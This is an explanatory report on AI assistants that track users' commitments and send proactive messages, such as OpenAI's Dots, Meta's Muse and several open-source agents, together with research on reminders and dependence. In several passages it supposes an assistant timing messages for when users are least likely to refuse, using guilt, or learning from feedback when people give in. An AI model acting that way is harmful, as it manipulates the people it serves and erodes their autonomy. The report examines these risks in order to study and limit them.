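# Dependence and manipulative pressure from AI assistants that track tasks and commitments

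## What task-tracking assistants do and why their influence is a concern

A task-tracking assistant is an AI assistant that records a person's tasks and commitments and can bring them up again without being asked. Suppose a user mentions on Monday, while chatting with one about something else, that they will finish a tax form by Friday. On Wednesday the assistant sends a message asking how the form is going and offering to look up last year's figures. On Friday morning it sends another, and the user replies that their daughter is ill and the form will have to wait. On Sunday evening it sends a third, asking about the daughter and remarking that the form is two days late.

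Many people would welcome these three messages, and submitting a form on Monday instead of never may save them a fine. Nothing about the messages is sinister, but they can affect the user in quite different ways, so it helps to have separate terms for them.

The tax form is a *commitment*, which is something a person has told themselves, another person or the assistant they will do. It counts as one even though the user never asked for a reminder. Each of the three texts is a *proactive message*, one the assistant sends without the user asking for it at that moment.

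A user who stops keeping a form in mind because the assistant will bring it up is engaging in *intention offloading*, which means relying on an external tool to remember a planned action. People did this with paper diaries long before computers. *Reliance* is the broader word for using the assistant for something, and it may be sensible or not. *Dependence* is reliance that leaves a person doing worse without the assistant than if they had never used it, or unable to stop when they want to. A user who files a form late when the assistant is out of order may not be dependent, because they may always have filed late. Distinguishing dependence from an existing habit takes a *withdrawal test*, a study that removes the assistant and compares users with people who did not have it, or who kept it.

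A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or much changing the money or effort they require. The Wednesday message would be a nudge if it came with the form already open at the first unfinished box. By Sunday the user may have *felt accountability*, the sense that they will have to explain their progress to someone, or to something they treat as someone. If they wince before opening the app, the assistant is exerting *pressure*, which is influence that works by making refusal unpleasant, through guilt, repetition or urgency, rather than by giving reasons.

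*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without their noticing. The assistant would be manipulating this user if it held the third message back until late on Sunday because the user tends to give in when tired. *Coercion* means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse, as if the assistant threatened to cancel Monday's dinner booking unless the user finished the form. Philosophers dispute some of the boundaries between these terms, but the clear cases are enough to start with.

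The tax-form user may become unable to manage without the assistant, and the assistant may push them in ways they would not accept if they saw them clearly. Either problem can occur alone. A list that never nags could still leave someone unable to run their own week, and an assistant that nags could make someone miserable for a month before they delete it, without making them more dependent. The combination is worse, because a person who cannot manage without the assistant will find it harder to stop using it when it starts to push.

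### Dots and Muse

Chatbots used to send messages only in reply to a user. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, a feature of its chatbot ChatGPT that did research on its own and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) carried the subtitle "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Jackson's *ChatGPT Can Now Deliver Custom Daily Updates* (2025) included among its examples a reminder to buy one's mother a birthday gift. OpenAI also warned that Pulse might offer tips on a project the user had already finished. This is a mild form of the tax-form problem, in which the assistant keeps sending messages based on an outdated record of what someone means to do.

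As an OpenAI executive, Simo made the case for the change in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She wrote that most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) still needed instructions, whereas the best human assistants anticipate what their employers need, and that wealthy people have always had such assistants. That kind of help is a real benefit and explains much of the appeal. But the comparison omits that a human assistant works for the person they remind, while a company with its own commercial interests runs the software. The newsletter Platformer raised a more practical doubt at the time, asking how often anyone wants a language model to interrupt them.

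Two products have now made this concern relevant to a large public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September.

At first, only subscribers to the more expensive ChatGPT plans could have a dot. The Pro plan starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). When Ortiz (2026) asked about the restriction in *Dots opens up*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that dots use a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help both the company and its users learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available worldwide on Plus, its $20-a-month plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the move as part of a contest between OpenAI and Meta.

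Muse is cheaper still, since Meta offers it free for most purposes and sells subscriptions to people who want to do more with it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the minimum age for Muse as 18, and OpenAI sets the same limit for dots on its personal plans.

Some people will encounter a dot without looking for one. OpenAI left the feature off by default for large organisations at launch. Since 18 November it has been on by default in eligible workplaces and universities unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

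A dot, one of OpenAI's AI agents, starts with what ChatGPT's memory already holds about the user and learns how they like to work. The user can then connect other apps from a choice of more than 4,000, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Between conversations, dots review the connected apps and run scheduled checks, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. This background research is read-only, meaning it can look at things but not change them. ChatGPT itself can also follow a single source, such as a channel in the workplace messaging service Slack, where a new message can prompt it to continue its work (OpenAI, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*).

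Muse, too, draws on conversations and on the services a person connects, which can include email. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes that the company with this access also runs the world's largest behavioural advertising business. Meta says it does not share conversations with its advertising systems. That addresses the worry about where the data goes, but not how Muse itself might use a remembered detail when it writes to the person who supplied it.

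OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a dot sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge describes a launch demonstration that involved the user's own behavior more directly. The dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar, and suggested two food deliveries with prices, all without being asked.

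These messages can now reach users outside the ChatGPT app. On 28 October OpenAI began testing a service in which the dot sends ordinary text messages to the phones of Pro users in the United States. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe proactive texts with updates "that may be relevant for you", a broad standard that could cover many kinds of message.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its agent Muse can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a person "only mentioned once". Once someone shares a goal, Muse helps them draw up a plan, organises their time around it and advances the work on its own. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. A sample message in Meta's publicity reads: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

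Most of these examples are errands that the software carries out for the user, and an assistant that can cancel a subscription itself has little reason to nag anyone about it. The concern is with tasks the user still has to do, such as signing a form, going for a training run or making a difficult phone call. The Sunday message in the tax-form case is an extrapolation from what the companies describe, but a small one, since a system that stores a passing remark, follows a goal over weeks and writes unprompted already has all the capabilities needed to send such a message.

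OpenAI tells users they can pause a dot at any time. They can also set Custom Rules, which block particular actions or make the dot ask first. A screen called Activity View lets them watch or redirect work in progress. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

Meta's announcement does not mention a pause switch, but it lists narrower controls. Users can choose which apps Muse can reach and how much it may do in each, disconnect a service at any time, and tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Forgetting comes closest to what the tax-form user needs, but they would have to realise that Muse had stored the remark. Meta also promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. A user could find out about the Sunday message in advance if the trail includes planned reminders as well as errands, but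 Meta does not say whether it does.

Nearly all of these controls stop the assistant from doing something in the outside world that the user does not want, such as sending an email, spending money or changing a password. Muse has a second AI agent, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. These are sensible protections against an assistant that acts wrongly on a person's behalf, but they do much less to limit its influence on that person. A message like "You said Friday" spends no money and goes only to the user, so a rule about purchases or outgoing email will not catch it. The pause button stops such messages, but it also stops everything useful the dot was doing.

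### What a calendar alarm cannot do

Software has reminded people of things for decades without causing much alarm, so the obvious objection is that these assistants are just more polite calendars. The objection has some merit, since the Friday message in the tax-form case does little that a calendar entry would not.

A task-tracking assistant takes over most of the decisions that a calendar leaves to the user. With a calendar, the user decides that the tax form deserves a reminder, writes it and chooses the time. The alarm then rings the same way every time, and swiping it away has no further consequences.

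It infers the commitment, to begin with. People say many things about the future that they do not mean as promises. "I'll get the form done by Friday" may be a plan, a hope, or a way of ending a conversation about tax, and software that files all three as deadlines will hold the user to things they never undertook. (How the software records a commitment and triggers a message is a technical matter with its own failure points.)

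Unlike an alarm, a task-tracking assistant also keeps the reasons users give for not finishing tasks on time. If a user says on Friday that a form is late because their daughter is sick, the assistant can use that information on Sunday. It can be kinder as a result, for example by not mentioning the form for a few days. But it can also draw on every explanation in later messages, and after six months it could set out a fairly uncomfortable history.

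The assistant also chooses how to word each message and when to send it. A language model writes each message afresh, so it can try a cheerful tone on Wednesday and a disappointed one on Sunday. In the dinner demonstration, the dot timed its message using evidence of what the user was doing just then. This is mostly an advantage for reminders, because a message that arrives while the user is at their desk with the receipts is more useful than one that arrives in the supermarket. The same information would also show when a user is least likely to refuse.

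Finally, the assistant writes like a person. Meta says that talking to Muse works just like messaging another person, whether in its own app or in WhatsApp, where many users also hear from friends and relatives. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users can name the agent, give it an avatar and customise how it communicates. OpenAI presents dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can also name, though its *Introducing dots* also calls them "an extension of you". People are more likely to feel guilty towards a named character that has asked after their daughter than towards an extension of themselves. Because Muse users can customise the agent's style, those who want curt, factual reminders can presumably ask for them.

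Memory, inference, timing and fluent language make the assistant more useful than an alarm, but they would also let it put pressure on someone. A developer could not remove any of these four features without making the assistant less useful.

### How little of the evidence is direct

Few studies test Dots or Muse directly, partly because both are new. In early December 2026, the oldest Muse account is less than three months old and the oldest dot is less than ten weeks old. Dependence may take longer than that to develop, and researchers can begin a withdrawal test only once people have settled into using the product. The companies' descriptions establish what the products can do, but they are promotional and contain no measurements of what happens to users.

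Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from older or simpler systems that share only some features with a task-tracking assistant. Experiments with plain reminders can show what happens to memory when a tool holds the list, but plain reminders do not adapt their tone. General-purpose chatbots use fluent language but mostly respond only when asked. Companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation, are more useful for studying guilt and attachment, though they do not usually manage deadlines. Coaching chatbots are the most similar because they set goals and follow up on them, but their users have signed up to be coached, while the person with the tax form only mentioned it in passing.

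## How an assistant records a commitment and decides to raise it again

Outsiders cannot inspect how Dots or Muse decides to bring something up, so the most detailed evidence comes from open-source agents, whose code anyone can read. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, November 2026) compares twelve such projects. It traces each finding to particular lines of code or of the prompt, the written instructions a developer gives the language model.

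Developers advertise four of the twelve projects as assistants for tasks and information, four as companions, such as a friend or partner, and one, Letta Code, as both. The other three are components that developers plug into other agents. The companions are relevant because they use much the same mechanisms as the assistants, so a developer could make a task-tracking assistant behave like a companion with little new engineering. Feng and colleagues chose the projects for contrast rather than popularity, so the findings show a range of designs but not how common each one is. They also read the code without running it, which establishes what developers set the software up to do, but not how it behaves with real users.

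In the tax-form case, the assistant had to capture Monday's remark, store it, become active again on Wednesday, decide that a message was worthwhile and send it. When the user replied on Friday that the form would have to wait, the assistant also had to handle that reply. A developer makes choices at each step, and the user sees almost none of them.

### Capturing and storing a commitment

An explicit request is the easiest to record. Someone who types "Remind me at 3 PM" has given the time, and usually the task, so the software only has to store them.

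Developers have tried for decades to spare users that step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on for the email program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, it filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. Its developers had initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

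According to Microsoft's *Cortana reminds you of the important stuff* (2017), the digital assistant Cortana recognised commitments in the emails a user wrote, such as "I will send you the report by Friday", and suggested reminders for them. The feature required the user's consent and a connected email account. The technology site TechSpot reported that a reminder for something due by the end of the day appeared at 3 p.m. Each suggestion could link to the original email, so users could compare the reminder with what they had written.

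The open-source assistant OpenClaw later had a feature called "inferred commitments", which could capture much more than promises. In a hidden background pass, a language model read the recent conversation and looked for reasons to check in later. OpenClaw's documentation gave the example of a user who mentions an interview the next day. In another example, a user says they are exhausted, and the agent may ask later whether they slept, even though the user hasn't committed to anything. The feature was off by default. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Automation*, the project's overview of its scheduling tools, lists the feature, but a later version does not.

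GAIA, one of the assistants in the study by Feng and colleagues, is more reserved. It can remember an intention that the user merely mentions, but it acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks. GAIA would presumably have stored the tax form on Monday as something the user meant to do, and not mentioned it on Wednesday. This avoids holding people to remarks they never meant as promises, but it does nothing for users who forget to ask for a reminder, who may need one most. The distinction between mentioned intentions and tracked tasks depends largely on GAIA's prompt, so it holds only while the model follows its instructions.

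People sometimes like it when software acts on a passing remark. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had mentioned a school she regretted not attending. After one of its scheduled wake-ups, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was moved. But nine of the ten women described their agents as romantic partners, and people may feel differently when a task assistant remembers a passing remark about an overdue tax form.

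An assistant can also infer tasks from messages the user did not write. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that works from phone notifications. The team chose notifications because they bring together updates about travel, payments, deliveries and schedules, and because users can grant or refuse access app by app. Reading them is also less intrusive than watching the whole screen.

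The software first discards unimportant notifications and turns the rest into "events", each with a source, a time and a level of urgency. It then attaches each event to an "affair", the team's word for a matter that spans several days and apps. If an airline cancels tomorrow's flight, the cancellation is an event and the affair is the whole trip, including the meeting at the destination. The software works out tasks from the affair, such as finding another flight. It weighs how urgent and serious each task is, how good the evidence for it is, and how much effort it would save the user. Depending on the result, it proposes the task immediately, puts it on a passive to-do list or drops it.

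The to-do list is a sensible place for doubtful inferences because the user can look at them without being interrupted. The report's benchmarks test how well the agent operates phones, computers and websites, but they don't measure whether people want its proposals.

What a system stores limits what it can say later. GAIA's developers instruct the model to treat the user's statements as evidence and exclude the assistant's claims, so that it doesn't later treat its guesses as facts. Miru, a companion app, also stores impressions that the model forms of the user. If a user said they planned to finish a form by Friday, an assistant built like GAIA would record that plan. One built like Miru might also record that the user tends to avoid paperwork, an impression the user never confirmed and may not know is stored.

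Old records can be hard to remove. GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside their replacements, so the Friday deadline could remain in storage after the user had changed it. Leon, another assistant, marks a record as deleted but removes it permanently only after a retention period. Ombre-Brain, a memory component for companions, uses a formula that makes important, emotionally intense and frequently recalled memories fade more slowly. With a formula like that, an upsetting exchange about a missed deadline could outlast the record of the deadline.

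### What wakes the assistant

The model needs a trigger to run when the user has not written, and the simplest is a timer set for an exact time.

Many agents also have a "heartbeat", a periodic wake-up when the model reviews the information it has and decides whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, whose default interval is about 30 minutes, relied on heartbeats to follow up on inferred commitments. The hidden pass stored the period in which a follow-up would be due, a short suggested message and the channel of the original conversation. At a heartbeat within that period, the model could send one check-in or dismiss the matter. OpenClaw also delayed every follow-up by at least one heartbeat interval, so that the model would not bring up a remark immediately after the user made it.

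Small errors add up when an assistant wakes often. A heartbeat every 30 minutes gives the model 48 chances a day to message the user. If it wrongly did so just 2% of the time, the user would receive about one unwanted message a day. OpenClaw's limit of three inferred follow-ups a day, which users could change, was a crude but useful protection against this.

The user's silence can also be a trigger. dylan-heartbeat, a component for AI companions, wakes the model when a set time has passed since the user's last message. Miru's developers tell the model in its prompt that silence may be a sign of restraint and that a long absence may be a sign of coldness. They encourage it to send a brief, casual hello when the user has been quiet for a long time or has not replied, but ask that its messages not demand a reply. The assistants that Feng and colleagues examined mainly treated the user's absence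 as a good time for background work, such as tidying up duplicate records.

Miru's rule would be a bad one for a task-tracking assistant. Some people go quiet because they are busy, asleep or looking after a sick child, and others because they find the messages unpleasant. An assistant that treated silence as a reason to write would send more messages to people who were trying to avoid them.

### Horvitz's rule for when to interrupt

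Once activated, the assistant has to decide whether to say anything. Horvitz's paper on LookOut treats this as a choice under uncertainty. The user either wants the service or does not, and the software either acts or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how good it is for the user.

Suppose the service is a reminder, and p is the probability that the user wants it, given everything the assistant knows. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

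- Sending: p × u(sent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(sent, unwanted)
- Staying silent: p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

The assistant should send the reminder if the first sum is larger. Let b be the benefit of a wanted reminder, meaning how much better off the user is with it than without it. Let c be the cost of an unwanted one, meaning how much worse off the user is than if the assistant had stayed silent. In the notation above, b is u(sent, wanted) − u(silent, wanted), and c is u(silent, unwanted) − u(sent, unwanted). Subtracting the second sum from the first shows that sending is better when

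p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides and dividing by b + c gives the rule:

**p > c / (b + c)**

If b is 10 and c is 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. The assistant should then send a reminder even if it has only a one-in-five chance of being welcome, which may seem pushy. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that a wanted reminder helps five times as much as an unwanted one annoys. Only the ratio matters, so the threshold would be the same if b were 100 and c were 20.

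Even if the tax form is very important, a reminder adds little if the user would have remembered it anyway, so b is easy to overestimate. With b at 1 and c still at 2, the threshold rises to 0.67. The value of c also varies. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. Being in a hurry can lower the threshold, because the user then loses more if the help they want does not come.

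Horvitz also considers a third option, asking the user. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than doing what the user wants. The software therefore has two thresholds. It stays silent below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. This suited LookOut, where a short question was less disruptive than opening a calendar over someone's work. It suits reminders less well, because asking on Wednesday whether the user wants a reminder about the tax form already reminds them of it. It is better to ask on Monday, when the user has just mentioned the form and is already in the conversation.

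In Horvitz's formulation, the utilities are the user's, and LookOut let people change them or set the thresholds directly. But the rule counts a message as a loss only when the user does not want it. Every reminder, welcome or not, might also leave the user slightly less able to manage without the next one, though whether this happens is an empirical question. Horvitz's paper has no term for such a loss, but adding one shows how much it could matter. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

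Let d be the dependence cost of each reminder. Sending is now worthwhile only if p × b − (1 − p) × c − d is greater than zero, so the threshold becomes

**p > (c + d) / (b + c)**

With b at 10, c at 2 and d at 3, the threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42. Under the original rule, a reminder with a 30% chance of being wanted has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so the assistant should send it. Subtracting d lowers the value to −1.4, so the assistant should stay silent. The user's wishes and the message are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the developer counted the later harm, d, in the second. If d reached 10, even a reminder that the user certainly wanted would not be worth sending.

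Developers could also count the company's benefit. Suppose each message is worth 2 to the company because it brings the user back to the app. Adding this to the original calculation lowers the threshold to (2 − 2)/12, or zero, so the assistant should send any reminder that has even a slight chance of being wanted. The same formula can therefore lead to few messages or a constant stream of them, depending on whose gains and losses are included.

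Several research systems from 2026 use rules similar to Horvitz's, but they differ on this point. In *PASK* (2026), the model chooses at each step between silence, a quick intervention and fuller assistance. Its objective is the value of the help minus a penalty for interventions that are "unnecessary, mistimed, or misaligned", so a welcome and well-timed reminder incurs no penalty, even if it is the hundredth that month.

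*PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that estimates both whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. The agent intervenes only if acceptance is likely enough, and it requires a lower chance of acceptance when it is more certain that the user needs help. Acceptance is a convenient measure because developers can observe it, but it is a poor substitute for what the user wants if repeated messages have worn them down, since they may agree mainly to stop further requests.

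*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) comes closest to accounting for d. Its formula separates the immediate benefit of a task from long-term benefits that the user endorses, and subtracts penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy. A developer could enter a loss of independence as a negative long-term benefit, but would first have to measure it, which is much harder than counting button taps.

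### Whether code or the model has the final say

A threshold helps only if it is enforced. In the agents that Feng and colleagues examined, a language model often decides whether a message is worth sending, and only some designs let ordinary code override that decision.

In the assistant Sentient, the model considers the timing of a suggestion, the user's priorities and its past suggestions. Code then applies numerical thresholds and holds back notifications during quiet hours. Miru also has the model propose when to speak, but the app runs several checks before delivering anything, including whether the user has recently been active.

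GAIA relies more on the model than Miru does. Its code checks a task's status before a scheduled run, but if a run starts by mistake, the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to stop without notifying the user. A cautious developer would combine GAIA's more modest reasons for messaging the user with Miru's firmer control over delivery.

dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. To stay silent, the model has to produce a specific stop marker, and almost any other text goes to the user's phone without review. If the model produced confused text and left out the marker, the user would receive that text. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, where nothing is sent unless the model explicitly decides to send it.

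The cause of an unwanted message is hard to identify from the outside, because messages from these assistants could look the same to the person who receives them. If Miru or Sentient sent it, the developer's checks missed a situation. If GAIA sent it, the model ignored an instruction. If dylan-heartbeat sent it, the software may be working as designed.

Delivery affects how intrusive a message is. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler. In one mode, an animated character asked its question and waited, longer if the user seemed more likely to want help. If the user did not respond, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on an email before turning to the calendar, and found that they preferred more time before an offer when the message was longer, up to a point. LookOut used this finding to decide how long to delay its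 offers. A text message is more intrusive because it stays on the phone until the user deals with it.

OpenClaw sent inferred follow-ups to the same channel to make them feel like one continuing conversation. This is friendlier than an alarm, but it also makes an automatic check-in look more like a message from someone who has been thinking about the user. The Alibaba system tries to make its interruptions more useful. According to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, it can do low-risk preparation first, such as comparing trains after a cancelled flight, so that the user receives usable options instead of "another reminder". It asks for confirmation before it books, pays or messages anyone else. Such preparation helps less with tasks that only the user can do.

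### What a refusal changes

When the tax-form user replied on Friday that the form would have to wait, they did not say for how long or whether they wanted to hear about it again. The assistant has to decide how that reply should change its future behaviour. The table shows the different ways five of the projects that Feng and colleagues studied handle unwanted contact.

| Project | Type | Reason for writing | Limit on writing | Effect of a refusal |
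|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Assistant | Explicit reminder or tracked task | Code checks the task's status; the prompt tells mistaken runs to stop silently | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer |
| Leon | Assistant | Something relevant in memory or context | Code avoids interrupting a recent conversation | The model interprets the reply, then code reduces similar suggestions and lengthens the wait |
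| N.E.K.O | Companion | Social contact, such as an invitation to a mini-game | Code pauses contact after a goodbye | Code lengthens the wait before the next game invitation |
| Miru | Companion | Long silence or an unanswered message | Code checks for recent activity | The response goes into a record of the relationship |
| dylan-heartbeat | Companion component | A set period of silence | The model must produce a stop marker | No specific rule reported |

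GAIA's approach is the easiest to build but the least reliable. The model may follow the instruction for weeks and then miss it once, perhaps because the prompt has grown long or the task looks slightly different. Leon's code is more dependable once the model has recognised a refusal, but the model can fail to recognise one. Feng and colleagues give the example of "maybe later", which the model could take as a refusal or as an invitation to try again. The user's remark about the tax form is ambiguous in the same way.

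Miru's approach would be the most troubling in a task-tracking assistant. Miru stores the user's responses to earlier messages as part of its record of the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows this record to the user. Unlike a cooldown, which expires, a note that someone resists reminders about money could affect messages about other subjects for months.

The Alibaba system also keeps a feedback memory of whether people approve, change, reject, ignore or complete the tasks it proposes. It uses this record to adjust the value it places on future tasks, their timing and how much it does automatically. Depending on what the developers reward, an assistant could learn from such data to leave people alone, or learn when they are most likely to give in.

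The most direct remedy is to store a refusal as a rule that code enforces, as Feng and colleagues propose. If the user pressed a button marked "Stop reminding me about this", the software would record the task as closed to reminders and check that record before sending any message. The language model could still generate a reminder about the form on Sunday, but the software would not send it. A button also avoids the need to interpret a reply like "maybe later".

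Some agents already let users stop wake-ups permanently. In Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats*, the documentation for the company's Hermes agent, a heartbeat that the user has paused or cleared does not restart by itself. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default. If the user deletes it, neither a restart nor a change of settings brings it back. The same update removed a feature that suppressed duplicate messages, and the developers warned that "repeated updates can be delivered". Routine software updates can remove protections like these, so developers have good reason to test them after each update.

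Quiet hours and cooldowns solve narrower problems. Quiet hours block messages at times the user has ruled out, but they need exceptions. Someone whose morning flight is cancelled overnight, for example, would probably want to know before leaving for the airport. A cooldown sets a minimum gap between messages, which limits repetition even if the model badly misjudges what the user wants. But it only postpones the next attempt, so it should not be the only response to a clear refusal.

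These remedies are plausible, but the study that recommends enforced refusals did not test whether they reduce pressure or dependence. Its interviews suggest that leaving such controls to users is risky. One woman restricted her agent to read-only access only after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She could do so because she had built the system herself, whereas someone using a commercial assistant can set only the limits that the company provides.

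Code is also much better at limiting the number of messages than at judging their content. It can guarantee that the tax-form user receives no more than one message a day and none after nine in the evening, but that message may still make them feel guilty about the form.

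## How reminders can make people dependent on them

Developers can limit an assistant to one message a day in code, but even that may be enough for the tax-form user to stop keeping track of the form themselves. Horvitz's rule for when to interrupt doesn't account for that loss, and only experiments can show whether it happens. Psychologists have looked for it mainly with tools much simpler than an assistant: coloured circles on a screen, a vocabulary app for schoolchildren and apps that track daily habits.

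### Why people set more reminders than they need

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on intention offloading, reports that 50% to 70% of everyday memory failures in diary studies involved something people had meant to do, as opposed to a fact or a name.

People can offload an intention by setting a phone alert or leaving a parcel by the front door. Either takes a little time and effort, so it makes sense only when it improves the chance of remembering enough to be worth the trouble. Gilbert's research group at University College London designed a laboratory task to measure how well people weigh that effort against the benefit.

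Participants see six numbered circles in a box and drag them to the bottom edge in order. A new circle replaces each one they remove. Some new circles appear in a special colour for two seconds before fading to yellow like the rest. The colour means that when participants reach that number, they must drag the circle to a different side of the box. They can try to remember this or set a reminder by immediately moving the circle next to the correct side, where its position will prompt them later. In one study, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

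The researchers then award fewer points when participants use reminders. Each special circle that a participant handles correctly earns 10 points from memory but only 1 to 9 with reminders, and the number offered for using reminders changes from round to round.

Someone who remembers 55% of the circles unaided earns an average of 5.5 points for each (10 × 0.55). With reminders they remember 95%, so an offer of 5 points brings in 4.75 per circle and an offer of 6 brings in 5.7. They should rely on memory when the offer is 5 and switch to reminders when it is 6. The exact switching point is

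**10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders**

which here is 10 × 0.55 / 0.95, or about 5.8.

People tend to switch to reminders too early. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, gave the task to 116 American adults, half of whom received no training. The untrained group got about 50% of the special circles right from memory and 96% with reminders, so they should have switched at about 5.2 points. On average they switched at roughly 4. At 4 points, reminders would have earned them about 3.9 per circle, compared with 5 from memory. Researchers call the gap between the best switching point and the actual one the reminder bias.

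Low confidence is part of the explanation. The untrained group underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and people who think their memory is poor have a reason not to rely on it. In an earlier experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, less confident people set more reminders even though their confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered.

People also avoid mental effort. Researchers made one group overconfident with easy practice rounds and praise, but that group still set too many reminders, which low confidence cannot explain. Paying people according to their score reduced the bias without eliminating it. This result also shows a weakness in the word "optimal", which in these experiments refers only to points. Engeler and Gilbert paid everyone $7.50 regardless of score, so it was reasonable for a participant to give up a few points for an easier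 half-hour.

Finally, people tend to stick with a strategy they have already used. In another experiment, researchers made some participants use reminders and others use their memory, then let everyone choose. Both groups tended to continue as they had started. This may matter most when a task-tracking assistant infers commitments. The tax-form user never considered whether a reminder was worth having, because the assistant began sending them without being asked, and the user may keep relying on them.

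Most of this research used intentions that depend on an event, such as reaching a certain number. *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* (Tsai and Gilbert, 2025) studied intentions that depend on the clock, which are more like a Friday deadline. Participants had to press a key 10, 20 or 30 seconds after an instruction while working on a demanding letter-matching task. In the first experiment, 52 people set reminders for 40% of the 10-second delays and 58% of the 30-second ones, and having reminders available made them more accurate.

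In a second experiment, with 96 people, participants facing the longest delay set reminders 64% of the time if they could always see a clock and 89% of the time if they had to press a key to reveal it. People might therefore want fewer alerts from an assistant that keeps their task list in plain view, although this result comes from a delay of 30 seconds, which is much shorter than a week.

Tsai and Gilbert's results gave only mixed support to the confidence explanation. In the first experiment and in the hidden-clock group, people whose confidence fell more at longer delays also increased their use of reminders more. The second experiment did not clearly show this pattern when the clock was in view. People with lower confidence overall also did not reliably set more reminders.

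Setting too many reminders wastes effort, but it is a different problem from dependence. To detect dependence, researchers need to compare how people behave when an expected reminder does not come with how similar people behave when they have never had reminders.

### A vocabulary trial with schoolchildren

Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword*. They followed 85 pupils aged 10 to 12, nearly all at German schools, who practised vocabulary in an app over 36 days. Every pupil first watched a video explaining why it helps to spread study over many days. The researchers then randomly assigned 43 of them to receive reminders of this advice on about 16 days, in runs of two or three so that pupils would find it hard to predict the next one. The other 42, the control group, never received these reminders. The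 app logged whether each pupil practised at least one word each day.

| Pupils and days | Share of days on which they studied |
|---|---|
| Control group, all study days | 71% |
| Reminder group, days with a reminder | 69% |
| Reminder group, days without a reminder | 60% |
| Reminder group, all study days | 62% |

Within the reminder group alone, reminders appeared to work. The same pupils studied on 69% of the days they were reminded and 60% of the days they were not (p < 0.001). Comparing pupils with themselves is usually a good method because it prevents a few diligent children from distorting the result.

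But this comparison assumes that pupils study as much on an unreminded day as they would if they had never had reminders. The control group's results cast doubt on that. Those pupils studied on 71% of days, so the reminder group did no better than them on reminded days and 11 points worse on unreminded days. On these averages, the 9-point "gain" comes entirely from pupils studying less when no reminder came.

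If an app company tests reminders by switching them on and off for the same users, it will count any harm on the "off" days as a benefit on the "on" days. To find out whether the reminders help, the company has to leave some users without them for the whole test.

Nobbe and colleagues suggest that the pupils had become too reliant on the reminders. Some pupils may instead have treated a day without a reminder as a day off, even though the reminders told them to study every day. A task-tracking assistant could have either effect. A user who is used to deadline reminders may assume that nothing is due when none arrives.

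The statistical evidence for dependence is weaker than the averages suggest. The most direct test compares everyone assigned to reminders with everyone in the control group. The reminder group studied less (62% against 71%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.106), meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The comparison between unreminded days and the control group was significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers added it only after seeing the averages.

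If the pupils were becoming dependent, their studying on unreminded days should also have declined faster than the control group's. It did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Vocabulary scores were almost identical, at 77% in the reminder group and 76% in the control group, but the pupils took their tests too irregularly for the scores to be very informative. The trial also had fewer than the 102 pupils the researchers had planned for.

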